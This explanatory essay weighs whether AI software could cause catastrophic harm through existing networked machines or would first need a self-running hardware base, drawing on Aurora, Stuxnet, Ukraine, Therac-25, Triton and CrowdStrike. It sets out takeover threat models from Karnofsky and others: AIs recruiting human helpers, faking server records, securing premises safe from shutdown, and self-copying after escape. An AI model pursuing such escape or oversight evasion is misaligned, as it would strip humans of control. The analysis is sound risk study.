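# Software That Acts on the World, Fixed Hardware, and What a Self-Sustaining Machine System Would Need

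## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on chips in data centres. Many of them only produce text, images or code, which have no effect until a person acts on them. Developers also connect such programs to bank accounts, online services and industrial equipment, where their output can change things outside the computer without a person stepping in. People disagree about how much harm this could cause, and much of the disagreement is about hardware.

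People who worry about AI point out that a program in a data centre with an internet connection and some money could hire contractors, order supplies or break into the controls of a waterworks, without anyone first building or altering a machine. Sceptics point out that the program depends on people, such as the technician who replaces a burnt-out transformer at the substation that feeds the data centre. If everyone died, they argue, the program would soon stop too. In their view, AI cannot do the worst harm until power plants, factories and repair robots run without people.

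### The argument from action

In its strongest form, the worried side's argument runs as follows.

1. Equipment with a network connection does physical things on command: it opens valves, moves vehicles and cuts off power.
2. People also do physical things on request, whether for pay or because someone has persuaded, deceived or threatened them, and a program can send the request.
3. The effect depends on the instructions as well as on the machine, so new instructions can draw a new effect from the same hardware.
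4. Some of the effects within reach of existing equipment and existing people are very harmful, such as a long power failure or the release of a dangerous pathogen.
5. A capable enough program, in the hands of a malicious user or with goals that nobody intended, could give the instructions for such an effect before anyone stopped it.

Conclusion: a program could do great harm while all hardware stays as it is.

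The premise about equipment is the easiest to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term "operational technology" for programmable systems that monitor or control physical devices and processes, such as industrial controls, building automation and transport systems. NIST says these systems are used in all critical infrastructures.

In support of the premise about people, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* makes a comparison with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The page, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on AI extinction risk, also describes a language model whose output brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. The parade is good evidence that people will go somewhere because of machine-written text, but weaker evidence that a program could steer them through a long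 and hostile plan, since going to a parade takes little effort and harms nobody.

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He reasons that most people would find this alarming, so a large population of AIs without bodies should alarm them too. The argument depends on the assumption that the AIs will have human-level skill and enormous numbers. Anyone who doubts either can accept the points about valves and contractors and still reject the conclusion.

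### The argument from dependence

In the sceptics' argument, an autonomous hardware base is a network of power plants, data centres, factories and robots that runs and repairs itself without people.

1. AI programs need chips, electricity and cooling, and the equipment that provides these wears out.
2. People do essential parts of the work of running, repairing and replacing that equipment, and some of the know-how exists only in their heads.
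3. A program that killed those people would therefore stop running once enough parts had failed.
4. Killing every human would take sustained effort, because survivors would scatter and isolate themselves, and a program that stopped early would leave them alive.
5. A program with long-term goals would avoid an act that ended its own operation.
6. No autonomous hardware base exists today, and building one would be slow and hard to hide.

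The conclusion is that until such a base exists, AI could not wipe out humanity and carry on afterwards, and that it would probably either not try or try and fail.

Much of this comes from AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society. The post gives graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, a life of about five to seven years. They are made in a chain of steps in different parts of the world, with only a few key firms at each step, and engineers learn much of the craft by apprenticeship. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that to do without people, an AI would have to take over everything from silicon mining and metal casting to final assembly.

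Even a very intelligent system might not be able to work all of this out alone. AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of its skills without practising them, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture far more easily than they would notice it deceiving them about its aims. This is a fair point about large factories, but it has less force if people willingly hand the factories over, because the AI would then get its practice by doing the work it was given.

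The premise about self-preservation is the most open to objection. AI Impacts restricts its case to systems with long-term goals and admits that an AI might, like some human killers, destroy itself along with others. Self-preservation also does not restrain a person who uses AI as a weapon, since that person may not care whether any data centre survives. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) names such misuse as one of the two broad paths to catastrophe that experts fear, alongside loss of control over the AI itself. To answer this case, the sceptic has to argue instead that the attack would fail to reach everyone.

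### The terms

NIST's glossary entry for *software* defines *hardware* as the material physical components of a system. In a washing machine, these include the drum, the motor and the pump. *Software* means programs and their data, which may change while the system runs. A new wash cycle that the owner downloads from a phone is software. NIST reserves *firmware* for programs stored so that they cannot change during execution, like the fixed cycles of an older machine.

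An *actuator* is a device that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as the valve that lets water into the drum. NIST describes it as the mechanism "by which a control system acts upon an environment", and says the control system can be a simple mechanical or electronic device, software, or a human. The valve opens in the same way for a clockwork timer, a computer program or a finger on a button, and nothing in it checks whether it should open.

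To *auto-actuate* is to act on the world through connected devices, services or people without a person approving each act. The term is not standard in engineering, and the closest established idea, the AI "agent", has no agreed definition. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University treats being an agent as a matter of degree, so a program that carries out a computer intrusion alone is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, a post about a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, is about the point at which a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. A program passes that point when it goes from recommending a detergent to ordering and paying for it.

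Auto-actuating does not require intelligence. A thermostat does it whenever the room gets cold. AI widens the range of actions a system can take, as two trials by the startup Andon Labs illustrate. The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026) describes how the company put AI agents in charge of a small café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The shop made more than $1,000 in sales in its first four days. Such an agent can do its job without a body as long as suppliers and staff respond to its messages.

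*Fixed hardware* is equipment whose physical form, and so the range of effects it can have, does not change while it is in use. A washing machine qualifies because new software cannot change its physical parts. Its *physical envelope* is the full range of effects it can produce, whatever software runs on it. This includes washing a shirt, ruining it or flooding the kitchen, but not driving down the street. The phrase extends a term from robot safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) defines a robot's work envelope as the volume swept by all its possible programmable movements. OSHA's technical guidance explains that the robot's design, including its number of axes, influences that volume. While a work envelope is only a region of space, a physical envelope also includes force, heat, chemicals and signals.

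Computers are an awkward case because of their signals. A server directly produces only a little heat, light and noise, and by that measure it is among the safest machines in any building. But its signals can reach actuators elsewhere, and the effects then depend on the envelopes of those other machines. Someone who calls a program harmless because it "only runs on a computer" has considered the computer's envelope but not the envelopes of the machines its signals can reach.

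A holiday home with solar panels, a battery and a robot vacuum cleaner is slightly like an *autonomous hardware base*, though no everyday object is one. The home may run for weeks with nobody there, but if the solar inverter fails, nothing in the house can make another. An autonomous hardware base would have to make the inverter, and also the machines and materials needed to make inverters. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* uses "human-independent robotic infrastructure" for much the same thing. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra requires more of her "self-sufficient" AI population, which must also be able to keep growing if every human dies.

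### Two questions that the dispute often merges

The argument from action answers the question of whether any hardware must change before the harm can occur. The argument from dependence answers the question of whether the hardware must run without people. One can answer no to the first question and yes, for some kinds of harm, to the second.

In practice, a scenario may require new hardware, hardware that runs without human workers, both, or neither. Sabotaging a power grid through its existing control system needs neither. An AI that persuaded a government to build new weapons plants staffed by ordinary workers would need new hardware but still depend on people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* mentions a world in which every household already owns a robot. New software alone might put those robots to new work, so machines could take over human tasks with no physical change at the moment of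 takeover. The same post's main scenario needs both conditions. An AI gains power in one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and only then attacks everyone else.

That post also sorts the possible outcomes by what they require. An AI that killed everyone, itself included, would need no robots, and neither would an AI that ruled over living people. Only an AI that meant to rule a world without humans would need infrastructure that runs without them. This argument comes from a forum post and has no data behind it, but people who disagree about much else reach a similar view about an AI ruling over living people. Cotra thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last human, or they would not survive either, but she finds it plausible that they could seize and keep control of the world while people still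 did key physical tasks.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects robots to take decades longer than Cotra does. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he accepted that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could replace human workers at a reasonable cost. He also doubted that people would put up with it, but that is a political objection, not an engineering one. The lack of an autonomous hardware base therefore counts heavily against a machine civilisation that outlives humanity, but much less against the other outcomes.

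### A scale of harm

Words such as "catastrophe" and "doom" cover very different events. Five steps keep them apart.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local accident | People die or suffer injury at one site | A factory robot crushes a worker who steps inside its work envelope |
| Mass-casualty event | Many people die in one event or a linked series, while society around them keeps working | A chemical plant releases toxic gas beside a city |
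| Collapse of essential services | Power, water, food supply or health care fail over a wide area for long enough that people die for lack of them | A national grid stays down for months |
| Disempowerment | Humanity lastingly loses control over its future, with or without mass death | An AI system dictates how people live and work, and nobody can switch it off |
| Extinction | No human survives | A set of engineered diseases reaches every isolated community |

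No numerical thresholds separate the steps, and they are not always ordered by death toll. Disempowerment might kill nobody, but it ranks above a collapse that kills millions because survivors of a collapse can rebuild a power grid, whereas disempowerment lasts by definition.

People conflate these steps in public debate. Axios notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. It then lists estimates of the probability of doom: around 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10 to 25 percent for "a catastrophic outcome" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. These estimates are comparable only if the speakers had the same step in mind, and Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses.

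Nuclear war is the clearest case of the two sides arguing about different things. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how his team examined whether AI could cause human extinction. The team counted only the complete loss of the species, and societal collapse "was not enough". By that definition, nuclear war is not an extinction threat, because the team concluded that some people would probably survive and might rebuild even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

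A person who fears what software can do with existing machines would cite the same war as proof of the danger, since it would kill on an enormous scale with weapons that already exist. The two agree about what the missiles would do, but one is asking about extinction and the other about mass death and the collapse of essential services. Mass death can fall far short of extinction. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive.

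## How can software cause physical effects when the hardware stays the same?

In most large installations, a computer now sends the signal that opens a valve or starts a motor, and the owner can change the computer's program. A Scientific American article on power grid security describes computers controlling mechanical devices at every level, from the biggest generators to the lines along a street.

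### The control loop

A control system can run the pump that keeps a town's water tank full. NIST divides such a system into four parts that work in a loop.

1. A *sensor* measures something physical. In the tank, a gauge finds that the water is 3 metres deep and sends that number on.
2. A *controller* compares the number with a target, which engineers call a set point, and works out a command according to a rule. If the target is 4 metres, the command is to pump.
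3. An *actuator*, here the pump's motor, carries out the command by speeding up.
4. The *process*, meaning whatever the system controls, responds. Water flows in, the level rises, and the sensor takes a new reading.

Each cycle lasts between a few milliseconds and a few minutes. NIST calls this a closed loop, because the result feeds back into the next command. An open loop follows its settings without checking the result, like a pump that runs from six to eight every morning however full the tank is. In manual mode, a person controls the system entirely.

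People supervise closed loops too, but they rarely approve each command. Some processes need a speed and regularity that humans cannot sustain, which is one reason NIST gives for automating them. Operators instead watch a screen and adjust the set points, often from a control centre many miles away. In one of NIST's example layouts, the centre collects readings from its remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends out new set points as needed. Remote sites often have a second connection that lets technicians log in to diagnose faults. An intruder who gains an operator's or technician's access can use the same connections.

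### One pump, many behaviours

Suppose the controller at the water tank follows this rule:

pump speed = K × (target level − measured level)

K is 50 percent of full speed per metre, and the pump stops whenever the result is zero or less. When the water is at 3 metres and the target is 4 metres, the pump runs at half speed. It slows as the tank fills and stops at 4 metres.

Suppose the tank is 5 metres tall, and the tank, the motor and the pipes stay the same in each of the following cases. If someone changes the target to 6 metres, the pump is still running at half speed when the water reaches the rim, and the tank overflows. If someone instead puts a minus sign in front of K, the pump stays off whenever the tank is low, and the town runs out of water. A false reading can do as much damage. If the controller receives the number 3 all night, whatever the true level, it pumps all night while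 the screen in the control centre shows 3 metres.

Older equipment was harder to adapt. A float on a metal arm can close a valve according to only one rule, and someone has to adjust the mechanism by hand to change that rule. According to NIST, digital controls have replaced mechanical ones in engines and other rotating machines. A programmable logic controller, a common type of small industrial computer, stores its user's instructions for timing, counting, arithmetic and control in memory. The same model can therefore run a car assembly line or a chemical process, and a new program can change how an existing pump operates.

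No program can make the pump exceed its physical limits, such as by running the motor above its maximum power or pushing water into a street that has no pipe. But those limits usually allow more than the owner intends, since a motor strong enough to fill a tank is also strong enough to flood the ground around it.

The harm can also spread to machines that never received a command. NIST gives the example of a fault in the communications network that a utility uses to control its transmission lines. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit might go offline, and the resulting imbalance could black out a wide area, including refineries, pipelines and water treatment works.

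### Four routes out of the computer

Software can cause physical effects most directly through industrial controllers. The equipment must have an electrically driven actuator and a programmable controller, and new instructions must be able to reach that controller. NIST notes that industrial control systems were once isolated and ran on specialised hardware and software, but increasingly use ordinary network technology and allow remote access. A permanent network link is not essential, because a worker can carry a program in on a portable drive. The software cannot turn a hand-operated valve, refill an empty chemical tank or replace a motor it has burnt out. Staff may also be able to switch the plant to manual mode, and separate safety equipment may shut it down.

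Vehicles and robots also contain control loops, but they can move, so the area they can physically affect moves with them. In NIST's example of a railway, the control system monitors conditions along the line and can stop a train before it enters a flooded section. For software to drive a vehicle, the motor, brakes and steering must accept electronic commands, and a program that runs elsewhere also needs a radio link. Software therefore cannot drive an old car with a mechanical throttle and no radio link. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can hit anything within its range but cannot move to another building, and a drone with a flat battery cannot fly until a person or another machine charges it.

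A program can also pay a firm to do physical work, and the firm's staff can operate machines that have no network connection. The program needs a means of payment and a supplier that accepts orders from customers it never meets. Holden Karnofsky points out in the notes to his Cold Takes post that renting computing time from Amazon does not require turning up in person, and that an AI could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The AI-run shop in San Francisco worked in much the same way on a small scale. But the program cannot buy what nobody makes or is willing to sell, deliveries take time, and a supplier may ask who the customer is.

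Instructing people is the most flexible way for software to cause physical effects, since one person can turn a valve, drive a van and replace a fuse. Ordinary alarm systems already work this way. NIST describes a sensor that detects high temperatures in a server room, prompting control-room staff to switch on a spare air conditioner. The sensor is connected to the air conditioner only through the staff, who would also switch it on if the reading were false.

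To act through people, a program needs a channel such as email or a telephone line, and the person at the other end needs a reason to comply. Staff respond to alarms as part of their job, so getting them to act on a false one takes little persuasion. Persuading someone to run a criminal errand is much harder. The software cannot force anyone to act. People forget, ask questions, refuse and call the police, so a plan that needs many people to do suspicious things can be stopped at many points.

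### The Aurora generator test, 2007

On 4 March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, tested whether commands from a computer could destroy a 27-ton diesel generator. Gizmodo's *The True Story of the Computer Worm*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes how the generator jolted several times, threw out bolts and bits of rubber, and stopped in a cloud of black smoke. The test took three minutes, including pauses for the engineers to assess the damage.

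Zetter reports that the team planned and modelled the test for weeks. According to Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*, a group of industry experts developed the plan. The team worked on its own generator, with full access to the equipment around it, so nobody had to break in. The test is therefore strong evidence that commands can destroy a generator, but it provides little evidence about how hard it would be for an outsider to gain the access needed to send them.

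Sources disagree about what the engineers sent. Zetter counts 21 lines of malicious code, while *Wired* and Slashdot both ran pieces titled *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator*. Joe Weiss, an engineer who later worked on a programme to protect utilities from this kind of damage, says in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that the right number is zero. He says the team added no software to the protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong, but destroyed the generator by using the relays' existing functions to switch it at damaging moments. If Weiss is right, even the relays' software stayed the same.

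Weiss believes that many large motors are vulnerable in the same way, and he complains that only two utilities used the protection programme. He also quotes an opposing view from the security company Dragos, which wrote in 2019 that producing such an effect by direct manipulation was "either extremely difficult, or outright impossible". Weiss replies that similar events have already happened, including one that damaged cooling motors at a US data centre. But he doesn't name the data centre or date the incident, so the claim is hard to check.

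The test generator supplied no customers, so there was no service to restore. On a working grid, the loss could last more than a year, because manufacturers build many large generators to order.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Security researchers discovered the malicious program Stuxnet in 2010. It apparently targeted the Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges enrich uranium gas by spinning it at high speed. An earlier version was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

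*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) compared quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to estimate the damage. It concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, after the number installed had peaked at 8,692. The centrifuges were fragile, and officials close to the agency put normal breakage at up to ten percent a year. Natanz therefore seems to have lost roughly as many centrifuges in a few months as it might have lost in a bad year without sabotage.

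At that stage, the evidence that Stuxnet was the cause was good but incomplete. The program could change the speed of motors while hiding the change from operators, and the speeds in its code matched Iran's model of centrifuge. Iran's president had also admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number" of them. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls that Stuxnet was written for, and a batch of badly made centrifuges might have failed at about the same time. A year later, Albright and Walrond wrote more confidently in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (2011) that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 machines.

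The plant's control systems had no internet connection. Albright and colleagues suggest that employees who had used infected computers elsewhere may have unknowingly carried Stuxnet in on removable drives. If so, the program reached the controllers through people, without anyone having to persuade them to help.

In *More on Stuxnet*, Schneier (2013) quotes the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, who says Stuxnet was clearly the work of a nation-state. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, mostly into one especially well-disguised method of causing damage. He says the developers needed a physical test plant for this method, with a working set of the same type of centrifuges that Stuxnet targeted, running on real uranium gas.

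Natanz recovered within about a year. Albright and Walrond report that 5,000 centrifuges were enriching uranium in spring 2009. The number fell below 4,000 in late 2009 or early 2010 and reached about 6,000 by late 2010 or early 2011. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) reports that hundreds of replacement machines arrived despite international sanctions. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when workers removed the broken centrifuges, though it stayed far below the machines' design capacity.

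In 2011 the plant needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce what about 4,820 would have produced a year earlier. Albright and Walrond suggest that Stuxnet may have shortened the lives of centrifuges it did not break immediately, but they also mention age and poor manufacture as possible causes, and the data were not enough to separate the three.

Jon Lindsay, a researcher on international conflict, uses Stuxnet to argue that turning code into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence easier, than people generally think. Langner's estimate partly supports him, since few groups could build a test plant. But Langner also says that the attackers chose to disguise the attack, so someone who did not mind being noticed could do the job for less. That attacker would still need detailed knowledge of the target. Albright and colleagues observe that, if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's makers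 knew things about its equipment that the international inspectors did not.

### Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016

In December 2015, intruders gained access to the controls of part of Ukraine's power grid and remotely opened relays, which cut off the electricity. They did not destroy equipment, as the engineers in Idaho did, but Weiss argues in Control Global that they could have, because they already controlled the switches. A relay that has only been opened still works, so engineers can restore power by closing it.

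The 2016 attack seems to have had a more destructive aim than the first. According to *Wired*, as quoted by Slashdot, it appeared designed to damage electrical equipment as well as cause a blackout. Both outages still ended within hours. *Wired* attributes the second attack to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, and Weiss links officers of the same service to the first. Like Stuxnet, both attacks had the staff and resources of a state behind them.

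How long a blackout lasts depends heavily on whether equipment breaks. Scientific American describes an exercise in which attackers entered several transmission substations and destroyed half a dozen of the expensive devices that keep voltage steady. In the scenario, an entire western US state lost power for several weeks. Nobody has carried out such an attack on a real grid, and the exercise's result depends on how its designers judged the supply of spare parts.

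A long outage would affect much more than lighting. A page from Senator Risch's office (2016), which presents the Ukrainian attack as a warning to the United States, lists air traffic control, underground trains, mobile phones, and supplies of water and food among the things a power failure could stop. The page promotes the work of the laboratory in the senator's home state, but its list is consistent with NIST's account of how failures spread from the grid to other services.

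### Karnofsky's answer about AI without bodies

Skilled people did the planning in all three cases. In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers what could happen if AI systems did it instead. He argues that AIs could be dangerous without bodies because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money through research and trading. To make this plausible, he compares them to attackers on another planet who have only the internet. He assumes that the AIs work together against humanity and sets aside why they would want to.

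The comparison needs a large population, and Karnofsky gets one from an estimate of computing costs. He supposes that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Then:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time

The computing power used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky compares this with 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. By his definition, each copy could do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. The number of copies depends on how much computing power each one needs, but this alone does not defeat the argument. If each copy needed ten times as much, there would still be about 30 million of them.

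Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he thinks the AIs could find premises that are safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent buildings and servers in their own names, so that the authorities would see only human property. AIs inside a company might fake the records of what its servers were doing. From these premises, the AIs could earn money, buy more computing power and build military equipment.

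Karnofsky thinks limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger, because anyone with enough computing power could create many more. A single escaped AI could therefore make a few copies, recruit some helpers and grow from there. He calls this part of the post "necessarily speculative".

The historical cases support the first step of his argument. New commands can wreck machines that nobody has altered, and people can unknowingly carry a program to computers isolated from the network. But none involved a program that recruited allies, held property or attacked many kinds of target at once. And although a state had prepared the Natanz attack with great care, the plant had more centrifuges enriching uranium about a year after the damage than before it.

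Karnofsky could answer that no state has hundreds of millions of skilled workers to assign to such a project. A workforce of that size would make it much easier to study manuals, write code and look for weak points in many networks at once. It would help less with jobs like building the test centrifuges, which required metal, uranium gas and manual labor.

The comparison with another planet also leaves out the AIs' dependence on people. The people on that planet have their own food and electricity, and nobody on Earth can switch them off. AIs run in data centres on Earth, where people control the power supply and carry out the repairs. The comparison is therefore useful for judging whether internet access is enough to do harm, but it is a poor guide to whether the attackers would survive the response. Karnofsky's answer to that problem is safe premises, and the Aurora, Natanz and Ukraine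 cases involved nothing like them.

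## How does the risk of software that acts differ from that of fixed hardware?

Software mostly changes how a danger spreads and how hard it is to find in advance. Machines without software can also injure people, for example when a boiler explodes. The table compares a program that controls equipment with a machine whose behaviour depends only on its physical parts.

| Property | Software that acts | Fixed hardware |
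|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | A new version can alter a machine's behaviour within seconds | Someone has to fit, remove or rebuild a part |
| Ease of copying | Another copy costs almost nothing | Each unit takes materials, labour and time |
| Shared faults | Every copy contains the same mistakes | Units can share a design flaw, but they wear out at different times |
| Reach over networks | Anyone with a connection and the right access can change it from afar | Someone has to go to the machine |
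| Testing beforehand | Tests cover a tiny share of the possible situations | The ways to fail are fewer and easier to list |

Software's speed and reach also help with repairs. A water company has to replace worn pump bearings one by one, but it can send a corrected program to every pump in an afternoon. An intruder with the same access can send a harmful program just as fast.

Shared faults matter because they change how failures cluster. Suppose the company has 1,000 pumps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, one pump fails per day. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is roughly one in nine million. Now suppose the failures come from a mistake in a program that all the pumps run, and that it stops them all at once. The average is still one failure per day, but no pumps fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and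 all of them fail on the other day. A repair crew that can easily handle a few failures a day would be unable to handle 1,000 at once.

A shared mistake has this effect only if something, such as a particular date or a new update, sets it off everywhere at about the same time. Hardware can share flaws too, and Natanz may have had a batch of badly made centrifuges. But parts from one bad batch tend to break at different times over weeks or months.

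Software is hard to test because its settings can combine in so many ways. A controller with 40 on-off settings has 2⁴⁰ states, or about 1.1 trillion. Checking them all at one test per millisecond would take about 35 years, without accounting for the order and timing of changes. Leveson and Turner (1993) note in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that software does not wear out, but that its design errors are much harder to find than hardware faults. They add that hardware failures are usually easier to protect against because there are fewer kinds.

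### The limits that hardware sets

All five properties concern commands, and no command can take a machine outside its physical envelope. It therefore matters whether an interlock, a mechanism that blocks a dangerous state, is built into the hardware or written in software. On the 5-metre water tank from the earlier example, an overflow pipe at 4.5 metres, wide enough to carry everything the pump can deliver, makes the physical envelope smaller and keeps water off the surrounding ground whatever program the pump runs. A line of code that stops the pump at 4.5 metres restricts only what the current program does within the envelope, and the protection can fail if someone changes the code or the sensor gives a false reading.

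A radiotherapy machine has to produce a beam that kills cells. Its makers cannot remove that ability, so they have to control when and how the beam comes on.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited brought the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, to market in late 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation.

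The machine treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much electron current, because a metal cone that evened out the beam also absorbed most of it. A rotating turntable placed magnets in the beam's path to spread it in electron mode, and the target and cone in X-ray mode. The main hazard was that the machine could produce the strong current while the cone was out of the beam's path.

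An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same two modes. AECL and a French company, CGR, based it on an older machine that worked without a computer, and kept that machine's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start. It left out some of the older safety hardware and relied on software for checks such as whether the turntable was in the right place.

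In its March 1983 safety analysis, the company apparently left out programming errors. It still assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy", and Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number.

Two accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 are the best understood. The first went as follows.

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, and the software began to prepare the machine for X-rays.
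2. Setting the magnets that steer the beam took about eight seconds.
3. Within that time, she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen.
4. One part of the program used the correction to position the turntable for electrons. Another part, which set the beam, missed the correction and kept the X-ray values.
5. The screen displayed the corrected prescription and the message "beam ready", so she turned the beam on.

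The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across. The beam overwhelmed the machine's dose sensors, which then gave a reading far below the prescribed dose. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", a code the hospital's manuals did not explain, and the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had done after many harmless stops. The patient died five months later. In April, the same sequence of keystrokes led to an overdose in a second patient, who died three weeks later.

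After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found it by working with the operator, who remembered what she had typed, though he needed some practice to type fast enough. AECL's quality assurance manager had told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but he explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Ordinary use would reveal this fault only if an operator made a particular correction during a particular eight-second period.

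Correcting this fault would not have made the machine safe. In January 1987, a different software error at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, let the beam come on while the turntable was in a position meant only for aligning the patient with a light. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the planned total of 86. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL had blamed a small switch, modified it and claimed that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold, though it never reproduced the switch failure.

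The best evidence about interlocks comes from a Therac-20 that a school used to train radiation therapists at the University of Chicago. The physicist there, Frank Borger, had noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he experimented and traced the failures to students' unusual ways of editing the prescription. The Therac-20's software contained the same error as the machine in Tyler, but independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on, so the error blew fuses and injured nobody.

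The comparison is close to a controlled experiment for this one error, because Borger could trigger it and watch the hardware block the beam. It is weaker evidence about the machines in general. Nobody knows which errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses, so it is unclear whether a Therac-20 would have prevented them. The two models also accelerated electrons in different ways. A lack of reported injuries is weak evidence of safety in that period, since a US government study found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of less than 1 percent of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

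A separate piece of software might have compared the turntable's position with the beam settings and stopped the treatment if they did not match, so the comparison does not establish that only hardware could have saved the patients. Leveson and Turner accept that programmers can build protection into software, and they also blame poor engineering practice, unrealistic risk estimates and managers who did not follow up reports. They relied on lawsuits, letters and agency memos. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation and that information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

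The eventual repairs changed both the hardware and the software. AECL added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse, independently of the software, and a sensor that let operators see the turntable's exact position. It also made more than 20 changes to the software. An inspection of the code for two critical functions found no errors, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, but the code was so complex that the inspectors could not be confident in its reliability. Engineers therefore fitted those functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

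### Triton and the programmable safety system

Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups designers still use. Many industrial plants have such a backup, called a safety instrumented system. It is separate from the ordinary controls and shuts the process down if pressure or temperature reaches a dangerous level.

In August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia, according to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute and describes Triton as designed to make physical safety systems stop working or work unsafely.

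The Therac-25's safety checks contained mistakes, whereas those at the refinery may have been sound until someone altered them. Engineers can adjust a reprogrammable safety controller when the plant changes, but an intruder who gains access to it can reprogram it too. Nobody can use a network to alter a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the gas pressure overcomes the spring.

Triton did not cause a disaster. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* reports that another safety system detected the change in the code and began a shutdown. The case therefore also supports using several layers of protection, even when some are programmable. Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. An attack that works on one controller would also work on a second controller of the same model running the same program.

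### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon program watches business computers for signs of intrusion. Falcon loads early in start-up and runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small files that describe new methods of attack. The company classes these files as configuration data, meaning settings for an existing program.

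CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of about 109,000 for each of the 78 minutes it was available.

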